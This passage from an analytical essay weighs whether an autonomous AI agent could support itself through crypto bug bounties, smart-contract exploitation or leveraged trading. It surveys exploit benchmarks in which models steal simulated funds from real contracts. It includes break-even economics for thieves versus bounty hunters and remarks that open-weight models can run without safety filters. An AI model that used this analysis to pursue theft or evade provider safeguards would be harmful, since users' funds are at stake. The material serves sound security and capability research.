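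Immunefi's position on AI is less clear. The terms that researchers accept before submitting prohibit all AI-generated reports, but Immunefi's *Rules* prohibit only those that lack the required information about the flaw's impact. An agent that submitted a valid, well-documented report would therefore comply with the rules but break the terms, and Immunefi reserves the right to withhold payment for a breach of either. In 2023 it banned 15 people for allegedly submitting reports written by ChatGPT, according to BeInCrypto's *ChatGPT Can Do a Lot, but It Can't Help You* (2023). Immunefi insisted at the time that ChatGPT could not identify bugs, which is no longer a good argument against current models.

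Immunefi allows each researcher only one account, which limits an agent that runs several copies of itself. Bugcrowd, a platform for security research of all kinds, holds human operators responsible for whatever their agents submit, a condition that an agent with no operator can't meet.

### What a search is worth

A search for a flaw makes money only if several things go right in a row:

expected profit = P(valid) × P(first) × P(paid) × award − cost of the search

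P(valid) is the chance that a search produces a valid report. P(first) is the chance that nobody has already reported the same flaw, and P(paid) is the chance that the project pays for a report that is both valid and first. P(paid) accounts for disputes, broken promises and identity checks.

As an illustration, assume that 5% of searches produce a valid report, that 40% of valid reports are first, and that projects pay half of those. Assume also an award of $5,000 and a cost of $30 per search for model calls and testing. None of these inputs is a measurement. The expected profit is

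0.05 × 0.40 × 0.50 × $5,000 − $30 = $20

An agent would need 100 searches a month to reach the target income. On average it would collect one award of $5,000 and spend $3,000 on searching.

The agent's income would vary widely from month to month, though. With a 1% chance of payment per search, it would earn nothing in about 37% of months, and in each of those it would still spend $5,000 on searches and its own computing. The chance of three empty months in a row is about 5%, so it would need at least $15,000 in savings to be reasonably safe. If P(first) fell from 40% to below 24%, the agent would lose money on the average search, and if a project requires documents that the agent lacks, P(paid) is zero.

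The size of an award is difficult to estimate because a few are much larger than the rest. Aurora, a blockchain project, paid $6 million for one report, according to Blockworks' *$6M Bounty Paid to White Hat Hacker Likely Averts Sizable DeFi Hack*. Wormhole, which moves tokens between blockchains, paid $10 million for another in 2022. Both went through Immunefi, whose payments to researchers had passed $100 million in total by January 2026. These two awards may therefore account for as much as 16% of that total. An average that includes them would badly overstate what an agent can expect to earn in a typical month.

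### How well agents find flaws

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, comes closest to measuring an agent's return from bounties. The researchers rebuilt 25 real software systems, most of them unrelated to blockchains, containing 40 flaws for which companies had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485. In the detection task, an agent received the code and a running copy of the system, with no hint about what was wrong, and had to write a working attack. The researchers counted the attack as a success if it worked on the original system but failed on a repaired version. They gave each agent up to three attempts.

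| Agent | Flaws found | Awards for those flaws | Cost of model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI, o3-high | 12.5% | $3,720 | $123 |
| OpenAI Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5.0% | $2,400 | $70 |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | $1,350 | $185 |
| Custom agent, Gemini 2.5 | 2.5% | $1,080 | $66 |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 | 5.0% | $1,025 | $203 |
| Custom agent, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | $125 | $115 |
| Custom agent, GPT-4.1 | 0% | $0 | $44 |
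| Custom agent, o3-high | 0% | $0 | $368 |

The best agent, which used the model o3-high, found flaws worth 30 times what its model calls cost. The same model also produced the worst result when the researchers ran it inside a different program, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model. The agents probably didn't succeed by remembering published reports, because most of the money ($7,920 of a combined $9,700) was for flaws that became public after the models' training data ended.

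Still, a real agent could not have collected the $3,720, because others had already claimed all of those awards. Each system was also certain to contain at least one flaw worth paying for. The best agent averaged $93 in awards and about $3 in costs per task. With the assumed 40% chance of being first and 50% chance of payment, the expected award falls to $18.60 per task. If only one system in ten still contained such a flaw, it would fall to $1.86, which is less than the cost, and the agent would lose money.

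Zhang and colleagues also tried telling agents which general category of weakness to look for, and the combined awards rose from $9,700 to $18,705. They point out that there are fewer than 1,000 recognised categories, so an agent could in principle try each in turn. Doing so would multiply the cost of each search, possibly by hundreds.

The agents were much better at repairing flaws than at finding them. Codex CLI with o4-mini repaired 90% of the flaws for $21 in model calls, and the matching awards came to $14,422. Some programmes for ordinary software pay for repairs, but Immunefi forbids researchers to submit fixes to a project's code without the project's consent. An agent therefore can't expect to sell repairs there.

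EVMbench, which OpenAI released in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec, tests agents on 120 smart contract flaws from 40 Code4rena contests. The best agent detected 45.6% of them and exploited 72.2% of a smaller selection on a private copy of Ethereum. The developers concluded that finding a flaw was the main difficulty and exploiting it afterwards was comparatively easy.

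*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026), an independent check, contradicts that conclusion. It tested 26 combinations of model, settings and surrounding software on detection, and 15 on exploitation. Claude Opus 4.6 came first in detection with 47.5%, close to the original best score, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first in exploitation with 61.1%. Other models also ranked very differently on the two tasks. Gemini 3 Pro came last in detection but fourth in exploitation, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came fourth in detection but tenth in exploitation. Most combinations had only one trial, so small differences between them mean little. But a bounty hunter needs both skills, and a model that does well at one may be a poor choice for the other.

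Peng and colleagues also suspected that the models had seen some of the answers, because about 36 of the 40 contests took place before August 2025. So they collected 22 real attacks that happened after all the tested models were released. The best agent still identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 gradable cases. Five agents each had six hours per flaw to turn it into a profitable attack on a private copy of the blockchain, but all 110 attempts failed. The agents spent most of their time reading code and querying the ledger without settling on a plan.

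A proof of concept for a bounty has to demonstrate the damage, but it needn't always carry out a complete and profitable theft. These agents could therefore probably have written an acceptable report more often than the 110 failures suggest. Zhou works for BlockSec, a security company with a commercial interest in the value of human auditors, although the attacks were graded automatically, which left little room for bias. Newer models have appeared since the experiments ended in March 2026.

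The detection scores err in the other direction, because both evaluations credit an agent for every real flaw it reports and deduct nothing for false alarms. An agent that reported 50 suspected flaws, only one of them real, would soon lose its account on a bounty platform, but in these evaluations it would score as well as an agent that reported only the real one.

The same results show why P(first) may be low. Six of the 22 flaws were so easy that all or nearly all of the eight agents found them. Anyone with a subscription to a good model could find these too, so most reports of them would be duplicates. Five others were each found by only one agent, and these are the flaws an agent has some chance of reporting first.

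### Two claims of $250,000

Some companies claim to have earned far more with AI than the benchmarks suggest. Grego AI, a start-up, launched publicly in May 2026 and announced that its system had earned $250,000 for finding a flaw in a major blockchain protocol, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI security startup Grego AI debuts, claims record $250,000 bounty* (2026). A thief could have used the flaw to take $27.7 million, so the reward was about 0.9% of the money at risk. The reward would cover the target income for more than ten years.

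Grego AI called this the largest bounty ever paid for a flaw discovered entirely by an AI system. It didn't name the protocol, and no project or platform appears to have confirmed the payment. The record is also doubtful, because Web3 Devs Underground's *The $250K Bug* (2026), an announcement for an online talk that January, says Gabriel Balko and Harel Rom had already built an agent that earned $250,000. The announcement credits the agent with ten flaws of high or critical severity in three months. Immunefi's chief executive was due to speak at the same event, which makes this account more believable but doesn't confirm it.

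Even if Grego AI's system did find the flaw without help, people did a lot of work beforehand. One founder, Justus Hanna, is a bounty hunter whom the company ranks among the top 30 in the world. The company says it developed its own training method and built a system that sends many small agents through the code by different routes, tests whatever they suspect, and discards what it can't reproduce. It also works with human specialists. One of them, a researcher with more than three years' experience who goes by *bbl4de* on Cantina, a competing bounty platform, has worked with Grego AI since March 2026. The $250,000 is revenue, not profit, and the company has not disclosed how much it spent on searches that found nothing.

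GatlingX makes a smaller claim for Hackbot, an agent it sells, that is more useful for judging ordinary work. The company reports entering Hackbot in seven public contests over two months. Hackbot reported 11 flaws, of which the developers confirmed seven and two earned rewards. GatlingX calls the agent economically viable but gives neither the size of the rewards nor the running costs. Even in these figures, from a company promoting its own product, most confirmed flaws earned nothing, so the probability that a report is valid can be much higher than the probability that it earns a reward.

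### What cheap reports did to the market

Writing a convincing report now takes almost no effort, whether or not the flaw is real. Cosmos Labs, which develops software for the Cosmos group of blockchains, reported a tenfold rise in submissions, to between 20 and 50 a day. Someone has to read each one. The Ethereum Foundation warns on its submission form of delays of several days because of a large increase in reports.

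Some organisations have suspended their bug bounty programmes, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* (2026), which names Bugcrowd and the software projects curl and Nextcloud among those overwhelmed by such reports. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* says that closing a bounty because of AI noise "is becoming a norm" among blockchain projects. The security firm sells an AI auditing tool, so it has something to gain from this picture, but it also argues that closing programmes is a mistake because it removes a way to report flaws that every other defence missed.

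Code4rena announced on 13 May 2026 that it would shut down, according to ThreatCluster's *Immunefi Takes Over Code4rena's Bug Bounty Clients Amid Shutdown* (2026). Immunefi agreed to take on Code4rena's clients and researchers, according to AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena's 'wardens'*. Code4rena promised to finish the contests already under way and wind up its partnerships properly, according to the exchange CoinEx's account of its closing statement.

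AI may have contributed to the closure, since contest judges face the same flood of reports, but Code4rena is not known to have said so, and there are other plausible explanations. Zellic had promised to run contests without platform fees indefinitely, which can't have left much revenue. It had also built its own AI auditor, V12, which it says matches or exceeds most junior auditors. With Code4rena closed, Immunefi's rules govern more of the market, so a ban from Immunefi now excludes an agent from a larger share of the work.

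An agent that submits good reports might benefit from a flood of bad ones if projects find an easy way to discard them. Projects still want to know about real flaws, and the agent would get a faster answer and face fewer rivals. Several platforms are trying to use money to filter out bad reports. Cantina's *Concrete* (2025), a bounty of up to $250,000 that has attracted 320 submissions, requires a $20 deposit. If one in ten of an agent's reports is valid and one valid report in five leads to payment, the agent submits 50 reports per payment. If it loses the deposit on each of the 45 invalid ones, it loses $900 per payment. An agent whose reports are valid half the time would lose $100.

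Cohen acknowledges in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* that a sham programme could collect deposits and never pay anyone. An agent with no legal recourse would be an easy target.

Other filters rely on reputation. A project that receives 50 reports a day has good reason to start with reports from researchers who have been right before. According to a commenter on Cohen's post, Sherlock, another contest platform, pays only researchers with at least two valid findings and a minimum share of valid reports. An agent could build such a record under a pseudonym where the platform allows one, but it would earn little in the meantime and would lose the record if the platform closed its account.

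Joseph (2026), in *Verifiable Bug Bounties in the Age of AI slop*, proposes a filter that would treat newcomers better. A researcher would attach a cryptographic proof that the attack works, which a project could check without reading the report or trusting its sender. That would suit an unknown agent very well, but it is not yet common practice.

Better filters would therefore raise P(paid) for an honest and accurate agent, but not P(first), because rivals with good models can submit valid reports too. The strongest competitors may be the projects. Peng and colleagues recommend that developers scan their code with an agent before releasing it, which removes the easy flaws before any bounty hunter sees them. Zellic estimates from more than 1,000 audits that about 70% of all bugs are coding mistakes. Language models are good at finding these, but less good at finding errors in a protocol's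 design.

New contracts appear all the time and not every developer will scan them, so some easy flaws will always remain. But competition for these pushes an agent toward deeper, more serious flaws that fewer rivals can find. Those flaws earn the largest rewards, and programmes such as Immunefi's own require researchers to show government identification for them.

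## What simulated exploits show about the money at stake

Besides the bounty offered for it, a flaw in a smart contract can be valued by how much a thief could steal by using it. Several research teams have measured the skill of AI agents this way. They let an agent steal from a copy of a real contract on their own machines, so nobody loses anything, and add up what it takes.

An attack on a smart contract either moves the contract's money or fails, so its effect can be measured in dollars. To value a flaw in ordinary software, such as a web browser, a researcher has to guess how many people it exposes, what an attacker would do to them and what the repairs would cost. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who worked under the Anthropic Fellows programme and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, add that measuring the dollars taken distinguishes agents that a success rate would rank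 as equal. In one of their tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both broke the same contract. GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because Opus went on to look for the same weakness elsewhere.

These sums represent theft, not income. A project agrees to pay a bounty, which is usually a small part of the money at risk, while a thief takes users' money without their consent. The sums still matter to an honest agent because they indicate how well agents can do the technical part of a bounty hunter's job and how much a dishonest rival can afford to spend on finding a flaw first.

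### Replaying old thefts

Xiao and colleagues published SCONE-bench in December 2025. It contains 405 contracts that thieves robbed between 2020 and 2025 on Ethereum and two compatible networks. An agent receives the contract's source code, its balances and a private copy of the blockchain, and has 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. It succeeds if it ends with at least 0.1 more of the network's coin than it started with. Ten models had eight tries at each contract. Together they broke 207 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

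Many of these thefts were public knowledge long before developers trained the models, so the models may have memorized some of the answers. On contracts robbed after the training data ended, the best three models together broke 19, or 56%, and took at most $4.6 million. The success rate did not drop, which suggests that memorization explains little of it. But the average amount taken per broken contract fell from about $2.7 million to about $240,000.

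Even that average is misleading, because two of the 19 contracts account for 92% of the money. The other 17 total roughly $370,000, or about $22,000 each. Xiao and colleagues also compared the size of 48 thefts with the complexity of the code and found almost no correlation. The size depended instead on how much money the contract held at the time.

This makes their best-known trend hard to interpret. They report that simulated revenue doubled about every 1.3 months over a year, rising about 920-fold from $5,000 to $4.6 million. The success rate rose 28-fold over the same period, from 2% to 56%. Without the two richest contracts, revenue would have risen roughly 70-fold. Agents clearly improved a great deal, but how steeply revenue rose depended heavily on which contracts happened to be rich.

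### A scan that cleared $218

The researchers picked contracts they already knew were vulnerable, so these results don't show what an agent would have earned. A real searcher also pays to read thousands of sound contracts. Xiao and colleagues therefore ran a second test on contracts with no known flaws. They started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed between April and October 2025 on Binance Smart Chain, a network compatible with Ethereum. They kept the 2,849 tokens that had traded in September, had public source code and had at least $1,000 available for trading.

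GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each went through the list once, in simulation. Each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in all. GPT-5's model calls cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. That left a profit of $218 (about 6% of the cost), or $109 per exploit.

The scan would have lost money if it had missed either of its two finds, the larger of which was worth about $2,500.

| Case | Revenue | Model calls | Result |
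|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | $3,694 | $3,476 | +$218 |
| Without the larger find | $1,194 | $3,476 | −$2,282 |
| Without the smaller find | $2,500 | $3,476 | −$976 |
| Even chance that a rival gets to each flaw first | $1,847 | $3,476 | −$1,629 |
| A 10% bounty on both flaws instead of theft | $369 | $3,476 | −$3,107 |
| Model calls 70% cheaper | $3,694 | $1,043 | +$2,651 |

The last row is plausible. Over four generations of Claude models, the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70%, according to the main text of the post (a caption gives 66%). Better filtering would also cut the cost, because most of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing. But rivals would get the same savings, so the even-odds row would improve only to a profit of about $800.

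The supply of new contracts also limits how often anyone could repeat the scan. The 2,849 contracts were six months' worth of new tokens on one network, so $218 works out to $36 a month, against a target income of $2,000. Other networks and other kinds of contract would add to the supply, and luck could change the total a lot in either direction. For example, the larger flaw would have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when the token had the most money behind it.

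An honest agent would have earned nothing from either find. Nobody had offered a bounty, the first contract's developers didn't answer when the researchers wrote to them, and the researchers found no way to contact the second's.

### The totals reported in 2026

In May 2026 a team at Anthropic updated the benchmark with 12 thefts that became public after 1 January, later than the training data of any model it tested. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at all 12 within eight tries each and took a simulated $35 million, $15 million more than the next best model. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. The team expected similarly capable models to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

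Cheng and colleagues estimate that simulated revenue doubled every 0.7 months for models since Opus 4.5, and every 1.1 months for earlier ones (the original post gave 1.3). The 0.7-month figure is based on only a dozen contracts, one of which only Mythos Preview exploited, and exploiting one more high-value contract can raise a model's total by millions of dollars. The trend also can't last long. Starting from $35 million, revenue that doubled every 0.7 months would pass $130 billion, Bloomberg's figure for all of decentralised finance, in just over eight months. Once a model has exploited every contract in the set, the benchmark also has little room to measure a better one.

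*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 541 past thefts across nine networks, reports an even larger total. In simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million from the 200 contracts in the exploit test, at a cost of $2.39 per contract, or about $480 in model calls. These figures don't show what an agent could earn in practice, because the researchers told the agents what type of flaw each contract had and which function contained it. That is a sensible way to measure skill at writing exploits separately from skill at finding flaws, but it leaves out the most expensive part of a real search.

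When agents had to identify the flaw themselves, the best one was right in 37.5% of cases. Agents did worse on recent thefts. For Claude Opus 4.7, detection fell from 36.3% on thefts before 2025 to 20.9% on later ones, while its exploit score fell only from 44.9% to 38.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that models had read about the older flaws, which helps more with recognising a flaw than with writing a working attack. If they are right, the older cases overstate what an agent would find in a contract that nobody has written about.

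### Why thieves break even before bounty hunters

In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) worked out how much a flaw must be worth for searching for it to be profitable. Their system, A1, gives a language model tools for reading a contract and lets it test up to five versions of an attack, with feedback after each failure. Using six models, A1 reproduced 26 of 36 past thefts and took $9.33 million in simulation, including $8.59 million from one contract.

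Their break-even model has a thief and a bounty hunter scanning the same contracts with the same tool. Each has an even chance of reaching a flaw first. The expected profits per scan are

thief: ρ × V ÷ 2 − c

bounty hunter: ρ × b × V ÷ 2 − c

where ρ is the share of contracts with a usable flaw, V is the average amount a thief could take from one, b is the bounty as a fraction of V, and c is the cost of a scan. Gervais and Zhou set c at $3 and b at 10%. If one contract in 1,000 is vulnerable, the thief breaks even when V is 2 × $3 ÷ 0.001 = $6,000. The bounty hunter needs ten times as much, $60,000.

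The factor of ten is 1 ÷ b, so it comes entirely from the assumption that bounties are a tenth of the money at risk. If bounties were half the money at risk, the factor would be two. Grego AI's claimed $250,000 was about 0.9% of what a thief could have taken, and at that rate the factor would be about 110. For small contracts, a minimum award can be more than a tenth of the money at risk. Immunefi's own programme pays at least $10,000 for a critical smart contract flaw, and a hunter in this model needs an average award of only $6,000. In the model, a hunter who scanned only contracts with a minimum like that would make money however little the contracts held. But most of the 2,849 new tokens probably offered no bounty.

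Gervais and Zhou fear that attackers will dominate because the money from each success pays for more scans. A $100,000 theft would pay for about 33,000 more scans, and a $10,000 bounty for about 3,300. The argument holds for bounty hunters, but it doesn't account for the contract's own developers. Developers who find a flaw before launch protect all of V, so they have as much reason to pay for a scan as a thief does.

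Several simplifications make both thresholds too low. The formulas assume that a scan always finds the flaw if there is one, but A1's best model succeeded in 54% of its attempts. At that rate, the thief's threshold rises to about $11,000 and the hunter's to about $111,000. The formulas also assume only two competitors. With ten equally good competitors and perfect scans, the thief's threshold would be $30,000. The formulas also leave out the thief's risk of arrest and the hunter's identity checks and unpaid claims.

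On average, real flaws clear these thresholds in one dataset but not in another. Across the thefts in CyberChainBench, the median haul was $49,000 and the mean $2.1 million. Expected profit depends on the mean, which is far above either threshold, but these thefts all succeeded and attracted notice. The two finds in the 2,849-contract scan averaged $1,847, well below even the thief's $6,000 threshold.

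Delay matters too, since a flaw is worthless once someone else has used it. Gervais and Zhou measured how long 19 of the old flaws had been open before the theft and estimated how often A1 would have produced a working exploit in time. With no delay, its chance was 13.6% to 46.5%, depending on the model. Starting a day late lowered the range to 7.6% to 27.0%, and starting a week late lowered it to 5.9% to 21.0%.

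The paper's abstract makes the effect look much larger, with a fall from 86–89% to 6–21%, because the first range covers only whether A1 finishes in time, while the second also includes whether the exploit works. Measured consistently, a week's delay cuts the chance by a little more than half, mostly on the first day. The paper says that half of the flaws stayed open for more than 24 days, but its table fits 24 hours much better. The thieves in this sample mostly worked without tools like A1. Once both sides have them, flaws should stay open for less time, and a day's delay should reduce the chance by more.

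### From a simulated haul to an income

Simulations also spare the agent several problems it would have on a live network, including the need for starting capital. In SCONE-bench, the agent starts with a million of the network's coins, which on Ethereum would be worth $2 billion at $2,000 per ether. A1 starts with 100,000 ether and millions of dollars in stablecoins. On a live network, a flash loan can replace such reserves for some attacks but not all.

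Peng and colleagues set harder conditions. Their agents got no hints and had to gather information from the blockchain and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. All 110 attempts failed. The models dated from September 2025 to February 2026. Opus 4.5, from the same period, broke 13 of 20 recent contracts in SCONE-bench, so the conditions probably explain more of the difference than the models do. Mythos Preview is more capable than any of these models and might have done better, but it got its perfect score under the easier conditions.

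Access to the models is another obstacle. Huang and colleagues ran their main experiments with safety filters off, under programmes that give approved researchers special access. An ordinary customer who asked the same models to empty a contract might well be refused. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, which took $44.7 million in the same test at $0.37 per contract, is an open-weight model, so an agent could run its own copy and nobody could switch the filters back on.

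The most serious problem is competition, which a private copy of the blockchain leaves out. On a live network, bots watch for profitable transactions and may copy one before it goes through. Other people also search for flaws, and they found both of the new ones that Xiao and colleagues reported. An anonymous white hat, a hacker who works to protect users, recovered the money at risk from the first contract and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agent found the second flaw, an attacker used it to take about $1,000. Two cases are a tiny sample, but they were the only new flaws found in that test.

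### More thefts in 2026, and AI's part in them

If searching for flaws has become cheap, thefts should become more common and typically smaller, because contracts that hold less money become worth attacking. The figures for 2026 largely fit this pattern. PeckShield, a blockchain security firm, tracked 16 thefts in January, about 40 a month from April to June and a record 50 in August, according to figures that zkSecurity collected. August's losses were $136 million, half of July's.

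The number of thefts kept rising after that, but losses did not keep falling. Coin Insider's *Crypto Hack Losses Fall 95.9% to $268.8 Million in November* reports that PeckShield counted 56 thefts in October and 64 in November. October's losses were $6.48 billion, nearly all from a breach of the exchange Binance. November's losses of $268.8 million were almost double August's, though about half of November's total came from an attack on a French bank, in which the thieves moved ordinary money to other institutions.

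Frances (2026), in *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026*, counts 325 incidents from January to October, against 120 in the same months of 2025. Excluding Binance, losses were $2.38 billion, about 5% less than the year before, so the average loss fell from about $21 million to about $7 million. Trackers differ in what they include. For June, PeckShield counted around 40 incidents and Blockaid counted 57, so the trend is more reliable than any single count.

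Most of the stolen money has little to do with the skill that SCONE-bench measures. According to Blockaid's figures for the first half of 2026, reported in CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* (2026), flaws in code caused nearly four out of five incidents, but thieves who misused privileged keys took about $790 million of the $1.1 billion stolen. An agent that reads contracts well would compete for the many small thefts and have no special advantage in the few very large ones.

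How far AI caused the rise in thefts is still unproven. According to Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink*, investigators judge whether hackers used AI by how sophisticated the attack was, what methods it used and how hard the target would have been to find. An investigator at TRM Labs, which traces stolen cryptocurrency, thought it highly likely that AI had helped with the two largest thefts in April. Some of the researchers Bloomberg interviewed treated the sudden rise in thefts as a clear sign of AI use in itself, but that reasoning is circular if AI is supposed to explain the rise.

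The April cases are also weak examples of AI finding flaws in contracts. Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year* (2026) points out that neither was a smart contract exploit, and says that the biggest thefts now tend to involve tricking people to reach privileged machines. AI might help with that too, but it is a different skill. Protos also suggests that part of the rise may be due to researchers now using AI to monitor blockchains and noticing small thefts they would once have missed.

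zkSecurity asserts that AI has sharply lowered the cost of finding and using flaws, but it gives no measurement linking this to particular thefts. Most of the other firms quoted on the subject also sell protection. Still, better monitoring seems unlikely to explain all of a fourfold rise between January and November, and simulations show that models could have carried out many attacks of this kind. AI probably contributed, by an amount that nobody has measured. Firm evidence would have to come from an attacker's own files or from the records of a company whose model the attacker used.

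## Trading: whether an agent can forecast prices well enough to live on it

To make money by trading, an agent with a wallet and some capital only has to forecast prices better than other traders do. It doesn't have to wait for a project to accept its work, as a bounty hunter does, or take anyone's money without consent, as a thief does.

Traders call this advantage an edge. It is the expected profit from trading, after costs, beyond what holding the same market risk would have earned:

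edge = expected return − costs − [r + β × (M − r)]

Here r is the interest the agent could have earned by lending its capital, M is the expected return of the market, and β (beta) measures how strongly the agent's holdings move with the market. An agent can make money for quite a while without any edge.

### Profits that need no skill

Suppose an agent with $10,000 borrows another $10,000 and buys $20,000 of ether, which then rises 10%. The agent makes about $2,000, enough for a month of computing. But β is 2, so the formula gives an edge of zero. Anyone with the same position would have made the same profit, and if ether had fallen 10%, the agent would have lost about as much.

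An agent can also collect steady payments for taking on a risk that others want to avoid. Suppose it receives $200 a month for promising to cover a $10,000 loss that has a 2% chance of happening each month. On average it makes nothing, but it has a 78% chance of going a year without paying out, and its record would then show a profit every month.

Interest on lent funds is the dullest of these profits and the easiest to get. Lenders deposit stablecoins in a smart contract, and borrowers take them out against collateral worth more than the loan. At an illustrative 5% a year, an agent that wanted to live on interest would need

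$2,000 × 12 ÷ 0.05 = $480,000

The rate rises and falls with demand for loans. On Aave, a large lending service, it has been below 3% in quiet markets and above 10% when many traders wanted to borrow. The agent would need to deposit $800,000 at 3% and $240,000 at 10%. Even the agent that spends only $340 a month on computing would need $81,600 at 5%. Either agent could also lose its deposit to a flaw in the lending contract.

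### The costs of one winning trade

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* follows a single trade from start to finish. Nof1 is a start-up that runs Alpha Arena, a series of trading contests between AI models. In October 2025, one contestant, Claude Sonnet 4.5, used a perpetual future to bet that bitcoin would rise. A perpetual future is a contract with no expiry date that tracks an asset's price and lets a trader control a position much larger than their deposit. Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position of about $67,000. Its leverage, the ratio of the position to the deposit, was 20, so the deposit was about $3,350.

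Hyperliquid, the decentralised exchange, charges its fee on the whole position. Its standard rate for small accounts is 0.045% on orders that execute immediately, so opening and closing this trade would cost about $61, which is 0.09% of the position but 1.8% of the deposit.

Slippage is the difference between the price a trader sees and the price the trader gets. It is tiny for $67,000 of bitcoin on a busy exchange but can be several percent when trading a new token in a small pool.

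Funding payments keep the contract's price close to the asset's. When the contract trades above the asset, traders who have bet on a rise pay those who have bet on a fall. Near the end of Claude's trade the rate was 0.00125% an hour. On this position that was about 85 cents an hour, which would come to more than $600 over a month.

Model calls are the last cost. Nof1 consulted Claude 443 times in the 15 hours and 44 minutes that the position was open, and Claude chose to hold each time. At the 6.75 cents per step assumed earlier, those decisions would cost $30. One call every two and a half minutes would cost about $1,180 a month, or 12% of a $10,000 account, even if the agent made no trades.

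When bitcoin reached the target price of $111,000, an automatic order closed the position, and Claude made about $1,840 before costs of roughly $100. If the price had not changed, Claude would have lost roughly $100.

### Leverage and ruin

Exchanges close a losing position before the trader's deposit runs out, which traders call liquidation. Claude's position would have been liquidated at $103,972, only 3.75% below the purchase price, for a loss of about $2,500. Claude had also set a stop-loss, an order to sell if the price fell by 1.5%, but in a crash such orders may execute at a much worse price. Daodu (2026), in *You Can Now Let ChatGPT or Claude Trade Crypto Futures for You*, recalls a single day that wiped out $19 billion in positions.

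Claude had two other positions open by then. The three positions totaled about $91,000 of cryptocurrency, 7.4 times the account's value of $12,296. A 5% fall in all three coins would have cost 37% of the account if the stop-losses had failed.

High leverage can ruin a trader who has a real edge. For a trader who keeps leverage constant, the long-run growth rate is roughly

growth = L × m − L² × s² ÷ 2

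where L is the leverage on the whole account, m the expected yearly return and s the volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns). Take a favourable bet with m of 20% and s of 60%. Without leverage, growth is 0.20 − 0.18 = 0.02, or about 2% a year. With leverage of 2 it is 0.40 − 0.72 = −0.32, and a typical account shrinks by 27% in a year. The average across all accounts still rises, because a few lucky ones gain enormously, but a single agent has only one account.

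A small bankroll creates the same danger without any borrowing. Suppose an agent wins 55% of its even-money bets, which would be a huge edge in a real market. If its bankroll covers n bets of a fixed size, the chance that it eventually goes broke is (0.45 ÷ 0.55)ⁿ. With $1,000, that chance is 67% for bets of $500, 13% for bets of $100 and 2% for bets of $50. But a $50 bet earns only $5 on average, so the agent would need 400 bets a month to earn its target income of $2,000, and its first month's bill is twice its bankroll.

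An agent that needs $2,000 a month to live on must make a monthly profit of 20% if it trades with $10,000, or 2% if it trades with $100,000. Even 2% a month, sustained for years, would be an outstanding record for a professional fund.

### Alpha Arena

The first season of Alpha Arena ran from 18 October to early November 2025. Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade perpetual futures on six large cryptocurrencies without human intervention. All six received the same instructions and the same numerical price and volume data, and none could read the news. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives the leverage limit as 20x. The returns it reports for four of the models differ from the balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which come from Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang.

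| Model | Final balance from Sina's returns | Final balance in ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,470 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,734 | $4,126 |
| All six | $43,173 | $42,298 |

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* and Sina both report that GPT-5 lost 63%. The six models together lost between 28% and 30% of their money in 17 days, depending on which source's figures are used. The two sets of figures may differ because they value open positions at different moments.

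According to Sina, Qwen made only 43 trades, while Gemini made 238 and lost money to fees and slippage as well as to bad forecasts. In early trial runs before the contest, Nof1 found that trading costs dominated the results because the models kept taking small gains that fees then erased. It responded by asking for fewer, larger positions and introducing leverage, which reduced the losses from fees but could increase the losses from bad forecasts.

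Qwen's gain isn't good evidence of an edge. Sina points out that the season had no bitcoin benchmark, so nobody can tell from the results how much of the gain came from market exposure. Qwen also tended to use high leverage, which makes both large gains and large losses more likely.

A second contest, Nof1's season 1.5, ran for two weeks from 20 November 2025. Eight models traded synthetic tokens that track American technology shares. Each model entered four competitions with $10,000 in each: a baseline, a defensive version with strict stop-losses, one where models could see their rivals' results, and one with high leverage. The models lost about a third of the $320,000, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, and made a profit in only six of the 32 entries.

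Grok 4.20 won with an average gain of 12% and made a profit in all four competitions, according to Azhang's announcement in ForkLog. The other seven models therefore had two profitable results out of 28. Grok's best result was a gain of about 35% in the competition where it could see its rivals. It made 158 trades there, while a Qwen model with the same instructions made 1,418. Qwen had traded with more restraint in the first season.

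Season 2 had not begun by late November 2026. Nof1 plans longer runs, web search and a comparison with buying and holding. Azhang told Business Standard that "LLMs can't really make money by themselves" and need elaborate software and data around them to have a chance. He has a commercial reason to say this, because his company plans to launch a platform on which ordinary traders can build such agents, but the results of his own contests support the claim.

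### Betting on events

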